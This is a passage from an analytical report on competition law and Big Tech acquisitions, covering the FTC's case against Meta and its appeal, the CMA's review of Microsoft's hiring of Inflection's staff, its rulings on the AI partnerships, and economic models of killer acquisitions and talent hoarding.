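Boasberg decided only what market Meta competes in and whether it has monopoly power there now. He did not decide whether buying Instagram or WhatsApp harmed competition, and he wrote that personal social networking may have been a separate market in 2012, 2014 or even 2020. He set WhatsApp aside early because both sides agreed it was not in the relevant market. The ruling therefore supports the claim that Meta faces strong rivals today, but it doesn't show that the purchases were harmless.

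The Washington Legal Foundation argues more broadly that a supposed monopoly that collapses during a few years of litigation, without a court order, was never a monopoly, because newcomers could enter the market. But TikTok reached the United States six years after Facebook agreed to buy Instagram, so its success is poor evidence about the years before. It also succeeded by making friends less important. Fewer than 10% of its users import their contacts, and they spend only about 1% of their time in its tab for friends' videos. Its success therefore doesn't show that a newcomer could easily have built another network of friends like Facebook's.

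### The dispute over dates

The FTC sued under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it go to court when it has reason to believe a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. A judge can grant a permanent injunction only after "proper proof". Judge Boasberg concluded that the FTC had to prove that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the trial. He rejected the FTC's argument that continuing harm from a past violation was enough, saying that a law allowing this might be sensible but Congress had not passed it.

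The FTC announced its appeal on 20 January 2026. Its spokesperson said Meta's market power "was on full display for everyone to see in 2020", according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). MLex's *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta* (2026) reports that in May the agency argued in its opening brief that the date of the lawsuit should govern and that no other court had required proof of a violation at the time of the decision.

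In the Texas Office of the Attorney General's *Brief for Texas, Alaska, Arkansas, Colorado, the District of Columbia, Delaware, Florida* (2026), twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia support the FTC. They say that in similar cases courts use the facts at the time the suit began to decide whether a company broke the law, and consider current conditions only when choosing a remedy. In a case filed in 1998, for example, an appeals court examined market power from 1995 to 1998. The states warn that Boasberg's approach rewards companies for delay. They also think a finding against a company can deter others even if a court orders no remedy.

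Meta answered on 20 August 2026 that the FTC's reading was unprecedented and contrary to recent Supreme Court decisions, according to MLex's *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case* (2026). It also defended the trial court's findings about the market. *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (MediaPost, 2026) quotes Meta as telling the appeals court that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of posts in Facebook's feed and 5% in Instagram's.

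A week later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argued in detail that Section 13(b) does not cover past conduct. According to the brief, Congress knew how to include past conduct when it wanted to, because another part of the same Act covers a company that "has been or is" breaking the law. In 2021 the FTC asked Congress to add "has violated" to Section 13(b), and the House passed the change but the Senate did not. The Chamber adds that the states' examples arose under other laws, which lack the present-tense wording, and that the FTC could have asked for a preliminary injunction if it feared delay.

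The Chamber also argues that companies hire and invest on the assumption that a completed purchase is final. If an old violation were enough to justify a breakup, it says, a court could break up a business over market conditions that no longer exist. But the Chamber accepts that Section 13(b) gives old deals no immunity, because keeping an acquired company can still be an ongoing violation if the owner has monopoly power now.

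The wording of Section 13(b) favours Meta, though the states have the better argument about incentives. Even if the FTC won on timing, it would still face a difficult trial. During the five years between the lawsuit and the verdict, the market changed in ways that weakened the agency's case. TikTok already had 93 million monthly American users in September 2020, and Meta had estimated in 2019 that TikTok accounted for almost a quarter of the user time Instagram had lost over the previous year.

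Koenig's *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit* (2026) reports that observers expected the ruling to be hard to overturn. Appeals courts usually defer to a trial judge's findings of fact but decide questions of law afresh, so the argument over dates may be the FTC's easier route. The court had not scheduled oral argument when the Chamber filed its brief on 27 August. In October the FTC replied to Meta and again asked the court to reinstate the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

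### Startups that need a buyer

A rule against buying startups can also discourage investors from funding new ones. The Washington Legal Foundation warns that, if the FTC wins, useful mergers will not happen and "startups that might dethrone TikTok will go unfunded". It does not estimate how many startups this would affect, because nobody can identify companies that were never founded.

Suppose the hypothetical startup from the discussion of killer acquisitions, which was worth 2 as an independent company, had cost 3 to create. Investors would not have funded it if they expected it to stay independent, but they would have if they expected an incumbent to buy it for 4. Banning the sale would then prevent the startup from being created.

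Whether customers gain from allowing the sale depends on what the buyer does next. If the incumbent shelves the product, investors make 1 and customers get nothing. If it finishes the product, customers may get something that would not otherwise have existed, even though one company owns both products. The funding argument therefore fits purchases like Instagram, which Facebook kept running, better than it fits a pure killer acquisition.

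The effect on funding also depends on whether anyone else would buy the startup. If a company that did not compete with it would pay 3.5, investors would still fund the startup under a rule that stopped only the incumbent from buying. The harm to funding comes from the difference between the two bids, and the incumbent may be bidding more because it wants to avoid competition. For the largest AI startups the difference could be substantial, since few companies can pay billions of dollars and many of those that can are developing AI themselves.

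### Fast change in AI

AI seems to be an even stronger example of a market that moves too quickly for one company to buy control of it. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown very large without being taken over, and the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen fast. People can also switch chatbots without persuading their friends to switch too, so chatbots lack Facebook's strongest protection. Buying one promising developer may therefore remove less competition than buying Instagram did.

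TikTok did not depend on Meta for money or computers. The FTC's study of cloud partnerships described how OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on large technology companies for both. Those companies also develop competing models, so they could raise the AI developers' costs or favour their own models. The AI developers' growth is therefore weaker evidence of an open market than TikTok's was, although their competition is still real and they may be able to use one supplier's offer to get better terms from another.

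Competition between AI models is also weak evidence of competition in the products their developers need. Nvidia's deal with Groq concerns chips, and its plan to buy Hugging Face concerns the distribution of models. Even if dozens of developers offered good models at falling prices, they might all need chips from the same company. Boasberg's method would require separate evidence for each of these markets, such as evidence on whether Nvidia's customers would switch to another company's chips if Nvidia raised its prices by 5%.

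The legal test may also be different. Rancour, Schwartz and colleagues, in *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge*, point out that the FTC brought a monopolization case, which usually requires a higher market share than a challenge to a proposed merger. For the latter, an agency normally has to show only that the deal may substantially lessen competition. If the companies compete directly, a combined share of 30% can be enough for a court to presume harm. Meta won with about that share, so its victory would not protect a similar company from a challenge if it tried to buy a direct competitor.

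The dispute over dates would not prevent such a challenge either. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepts that an unlawful acquisition can be "about to violate" the law before it closes. Speed still helps the companies in another way, because they can argue that today's market shares predict little about the next few years. Rancour and colleagues advise technology companies to collect evidence for that argument.

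## The points that decide the dispute

Facebook bought whole companies, while many AI deals take only a startup's people and a licence to its technology. Whether the Facebook precedent fits these deals depends on three questions: can hiring a team amount to a merger, would the startup have become a serious rival, and how likely must that be before a regulator steps in? Microsoft's 2024 deal with the chatbot maker Inflection is the best test case. The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which took over the OFT's merger work in 2014, reviewed the deal and published its reasoning.

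### What Microsoft obtained from Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. It trained its own foundation models, the large AI models on which chatbots and other products are built. In May 2023 it released Pi, a free chatbot that it designed as a friendly companion and promoted for its emotional intelligence. Microsoft had already invested in Inflection and given it a line of credit before the two companies made their deal in March 2024. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists its parts:

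1. Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist.
2. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property.
3. Microsoft also paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring.
4. It increased Inflection's line of credit and removed restrictions on how Inflection could use the money.
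5. Some of the former employees would give Inflection technical help during a transition period.

The CMA removed the sums from the published decision, but press reports put the total at about $650 million. Inflection kept Pi, appointed a new chief executive and focused on selling its models to businesses. Five months later it announced a limit on how much free users could chat with Pi.

### Whether hiring a team can be a merger

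The CMA can review a deal only if it creates a "relevant merger situation", which means that two enterprises come under common ownership or control and the deal meets a size test. The law defines an enterprise as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business", so a buyer can acquire one without acquiring a company.

Microsoft said it had obtained only "bare assets", the staff and technology that any growing company could acquire on the open market. Each employee who joined had resigned and accepted a separate offer that didn't depend on anyone else accepting, and some people stayed or went elsewhere. According to Microsoft, the licence only protected its new employees from lawsuits if they used what they already knew. Inflection still owned Pi and could license its technology to anyone.

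The CMA applied a distinction from a 2015 UK Supreme Court case about a cross-Channel ferry company. It asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by acquiring the same things separately, and whether the extra benefit came from their earlier combination at Inflection. It concluded that Microsoft had gained a team with established projects, shared know-how and ways of working that could immediately continue its work on consumer AI. AI technology also goes out of date quickly unless the people who understand it keep developing it. The CMA therefore held that the team and its know-how amounted to an enterprise, even without the licence.

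The waiver is strong evidence for the CMA's view. Microsoft made the job offers only after getting it, and a company hiring staff in the ordinary way doesn't usually pay their old employer's shareholders. But the decision sets no minimum number of employees, and its reasoning applies less clearly where a buyer hires only part of a team, as Google did in its deals with Character.AI and Windsurf.

Other authorities reached similar conclusions about Inflection but could do less about it. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger. Seven EU countries had asked it to investigate, but they withdrew their requests in September 2024, after the EU's highest court ruled that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. In November 2024, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, said that hiring a team can fall under merger control and that this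 deal did so in principle, but it could not review the deal because Inflection had too little business in Germany. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that the US FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid notifying regulators.

### How ChatGPT brought the deal under review

Inflection earned too little in the UK to meet the turnover test, then set at £70 million, so the CMA used the share-of-supply test instead. This test covers a deal between two suppliers of the same kind of product or service if together they account for at least 25% of UK supply and the deal increases that share. The CMA has wide discretion over how to describe the product and measure the share.

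The CMA measured shares by visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi each had less than 5%, so their combined share was far below the threshold. But the CMA also counted ChatGPT's 60% to 70% as Microsoft's, because Microsoft's investment in OpenAI had given it the ability to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. With ChatGPT included, Pi's small share was enough of an increase to meet the test. Microsoft objected that the employees it hired did not own a chatbot and so brought no share. The figures left out use through phone apps, but the CMA accepted that limitation because the test only determines whether it may review a deal and does not measure market power.

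The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has since changed these tests. It raised the turnover threshold to £100 million from January 2025. It also lets the CMA review a deal if one company has at least a third of the UK supply of a product or service and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a link to the UK. The two companies need not sell the same thing. Microsoft could probably meet this new test through one of its older products, so the CMA would no longer have to rely on ChatGPT. In 2025 the government promised to consult on making the share-of-supply and influence tests more predictable, which could narrow them.

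### Why the CMA did not review the AI partnerships

British law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect a company's policy. The second is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy, and the highest is outright legal control. An investor that reaches any of these levels, or moves from one to the next, may have created a merger.

Microsoft's deal with the French developer Mistral was the easiest case. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), Microsoft had invested €15 million in bonds that would convert into less than 1% of Mistral's shares, and it had no seat on the board. Mistral bought most of its computing power elsewhere and offered its models through other companies, so the CMA found no material influence.

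Google's stake in Anthropic was larger, but the shares carried no votes. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) adds that Google had no right to a board seat and that the computing and distribution agreements were not exclusive. Google could consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on important business matters, but other investors had the same or similar rights. The CMA again found no material influence.

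Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic and had similar consultation rights. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) does not decide whether Amazon had gained material influence, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the CMA found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied 25%. A deal like this might qualify for review under the new test if Amazon has a third of the UK supply of any product or service, such as cloud computing, and has gained material influence.

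The OpenAI case took much longer. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Microsoft announced that it had hired him and offered jobs to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow. Most of the staff threatened to do so, and Altman returned within days. If they had left, Microsoft would have carried out a far larger version of the Inflection deal. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that the agency asked for comments that December, opened its formal inquiry on 4 March 2025 and closed it the next day.

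The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concludes that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control, partly because OpenAI had recently gained more freedom to buy computing power elsewhere. Because Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, nothing had changed that would count as a new merger. The CMA added that this finding did not rule out competition concerns about the partnership.

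A footnote in the CMA's decision describes the closest parallel to Instagram in any of these cases. The CMA did not investigate Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in Britain. By the time OpenAI had become a leading developer, the deadline for reviewing that investment had passed.

### Whether Inflection would have become a rival

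Once the CMA had established that it could review the Inflection deal, it had to decide whether there was a realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition. It compared the situation after the deal with the conditions just before it, since nobody had proposed a different counterfactual. It also considered what Inflection planned to build, so it did not assume that the company would have stayed the same without the deal.

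The CMA found little sign that Inflection would become a rival. Its chatbot, Pi, ranked tenth of the 14 the CMA compared and was much smaller than the ninth. Pi's share of visits did not grow in early 2024, while many competitors gained users. Inflection's model performed about as well as many others on standard tests. Competitors could readily copy Pi's features if users came to value them, and several barely knew the product. Inflection's plans to supply businesses were at an early stage, and the potential customers the CMA contacted saw nothing distinctive about its models.

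Microsoft's documents contained few references to Inflection and no sign that Microsoft was responding to its plans. Facebook's executives, by contrast, discussed Instagram as a threat, and Instagram was growing fast when Facebook bought it. On the evidence the CMA published, Inflection was a much weaker potential competitor than Instagram.

The decision is less convincing about what the team might have built next. The CMA described the team as the core of the business when deciding whether it could review the deal, but relied heavily on Pi's poor performance when deciding whether the deal did harm. Two competitors named Inflection's engineers and managers among its main strengths, and a talented team can abandon one product and succeed with another. The CMA considered this possibility but judged that Inflection would probably continue to struggle. Outsiders can't check that judgment because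 the CMA removed much of the evidence for it from the published version.

The CMA's clearance of this deal is also weak evidence of how it would treat deals with stronger startups. In the same comparison, Character.AI had 5% to 10% of UK visits and Google's chatbot had 10% to 20%, so their combined share was between 15% and 30%, perhaps enough to meet the 25% test. Google hired Character.AI's founders that August, but before applying that test, the CMA would have had to decide whether hiring only some of the researchers created a merger.

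### Why a discontinued product proves little

Large technology companies often discontinue the products they buy. *Mergers in the Digital Economy* (2021), by the economists Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch, examined 175 acquisitions by Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft from 2015 to 2017. The buyers had discontinued most of the products, but the study identified only one possible killer acquisition, Facebook's purchase of the photo-filter app Masquerade. *Big Tech Acquisitions* (2021), by Pauline Affeldt and Reinhold Kesler, followed more than 50 Android apps that the same five companies bought between 2015 and 2019. About half were discontinued. The rest were usually free but requested more access to users' private data.

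A buyer may close a product because it wanted the staff, because it has built the technology into its own service, or because the product was failing. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2025) gives the example of Drop.io, a successful file-sharing service that Facebook bought and promptly closed in 2010. Facebook gave Drop.io's chief executive, Sam Lessin, a new job, and the paper treats the deal as an acqui-hire, not a killer acquisition.

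To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know whether buyers close competing products more often than other products. The drug-industry study could make that comparison because it had records of each project. Counts of discontinued apps don't allow the comparison, so they cannot establish whether killer acquisitions are common in technology. Many of the acquired companies are also too small to leave much of a record. Benkert and colleagues cite FTC figures on deals that the same five companies did not have to report between 2010 and 2019. About 65% of these deals cost less than $25 million, and more than half involved startups with fewer than ten employees.

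### Keeping talent away from a competitor

The FTC's case against Meta and the CMA's review of Inflection both concerned whether a deal removed a competing product. Benkert and colleagues argue that an acqui-hire can do harm even if the startup would never have competed with the buyer. In their model, two large companies compete with each other while a startup works in a separate market. Either company can buy the startup, close it and put its staff to work. The staff may be a good or a poor match for each company, and each company learns its own match only by getting to know the startup.

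A company with a poor match would lose money on the deal itself. It may still buy the startup if it finds it first, because the other company might turn out to be a good match and become a much stronger competitor. Suppose that each company now earns P and that the startup is worth V, which is also its price. A poorly matched buyer would earn L before paying that price, and would earn only R if a well-matched competitor bought the startup instead. It will buy the startup if the chance of a well-matched competitor is at least

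(V + P − L) / (P − R).

The top of the fraction is the loss on the deal, and the bottom is the damage the purchase prevents. With invented figures of P = 100, V = 10, L = 106 and R = 80, the company loses 4 on the deal but avoids a possible loss of 20, so it buys the startup if it thinks there is at least a 20% chance that its competitor would be a good match. The startup's staff then produce less than they did before, an outcome Benkert and colleagues call talent hoarding.

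In an acqui-hire, customers lose the startup's product but may benefit if the buyer becomes more efficient. Suppose that customers get a value of 100 from the two large companies and 10 from the startup, and that they lose the 10 in any purchase. A poorly matched purchase raises the value they get from the large companies to 104, and a well-matched one raises it to 120. If fewer than 20% of matches are good, poorly matched companies don't buy, so the deals that happen benefit customers. Between 20% and 37.5%, poorly matched companies also buy, and customers would on average be better off if acqui-hires were banned. Above 37.5%, good matches are common enough for customers to gain on average.

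A regulator therefore can't assume that a deal is harmless just because the two companies sell different things. It would have to judge how well a group of engineers suits each possible employer, which is difficult. Technology poses less of a problem because a buyer that can't make good use of a patent can license it to a competitor that can, but it can't do this with engineers.

Benkert and colleagues also show where their argument weakens. Talent hoarding is less likely if both companies know about the startup and bid at the same time, if the startup can demand a high price, or if there are many competitors. It is more likely if a dominant company faces a challenger. The best-known AI deals fit the model poorly in some respects, because the whole industry already knew Suleyman and Character.AI's founder Noam Shazeer, and Google reportedly paid a high price in the Character.AI deal. The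 theory fits deals for small, little-known teams better, but regulators are least likely to notice those. Benkert and colleagues conclude that acqui-hires may deserve attention, but perhaps less than conventional mergers.

Two other findings suggest that acquisitions may harm employees. A 2025 model by Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke shows that buying a startup can lower wages by removing a competing employer. Studies of workers' careers have found that people who join a company through an acqui-hire leave sooner than ordinary recruits. That could be a sign that the buyer was hoarding talent, but people who choose to work at startups may simply dislike large companies.

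### How likely the harm must be

Few startups become serious rivals, so a regulator that waits until success is likely will rarely act in time. The CMA can find harm in the loss of a company's efforts to compete, even if the outcome of those efforts was uncertain. It noted in the Inflection decision that it does not have to show that a new product would probably have succeeded. But to block a deal after an in-depth review, it must find that a substantial lessening of competition is more likely than not.

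*Unlocking Digital Competition* (2019), a review for the British government led by the economist Jason Furman, noted that the five largest technology companies had made more than 400 acquisitions in ten years and that regulators had blocked none. It recommended a "balance of harms" test, under which the CMA would consider how large the possible harm was as well as how likely. The 2024 Act does not include this test.

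Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten similar deals has a 20% chance of removing a major rival, which would do customers 100 units of harm, and an 80% chance of bringing them 10 units of benefit. Under the present test, the CMA would approve all ten, since each is unlikely to do harm. On average, though, two would do 200 units of harm in total and the other eight would bring only 80 units of benefit, so the CMA would block all ten under Furman's test.

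Eight of the ten blocked deals would have been harmless, which is the main objection to the proposal. Blocking them would hurt the companies involved and investors who hoped to sell. This doesn't refute the proposal, because the calculation already includes the lost benefits of those eight deals. But the calculation leaves out the startups that investors would no longer fund, and including them could change the result.

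A more serious problem is that the answer depends on numbers nobody can measure well. With the same costs and benefits, blocking the deals is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above about 9%. The drug study's estimated share of killer acquisitions is below 9% among all deals taken together, but well above it among deals where the products overlapped. If technology deals followed the same pattern, a general ban would do more harm than good, while a ban on purchases of overlapping products would help. The estimated size of the harm matters just as much as its probability. If a regulator assumed that any AI startup might become the next dominant company, and put the possible loss at 2,000 instead of 100, a 0.5% chance of harm would be enough to justify blocking a deal.

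A regulator applying Furman's test would therefore need evidence about the particular startup, such as fast growth, products that are hard to copy, or a buyer that privately treats it as a threat. In 2012 Instagram was growing fast, and Facebook privately treated it as a threat. The CMA found none of the three kinds of evidence at Inflection, so it would probably have cleared that deal under Furman's test too.
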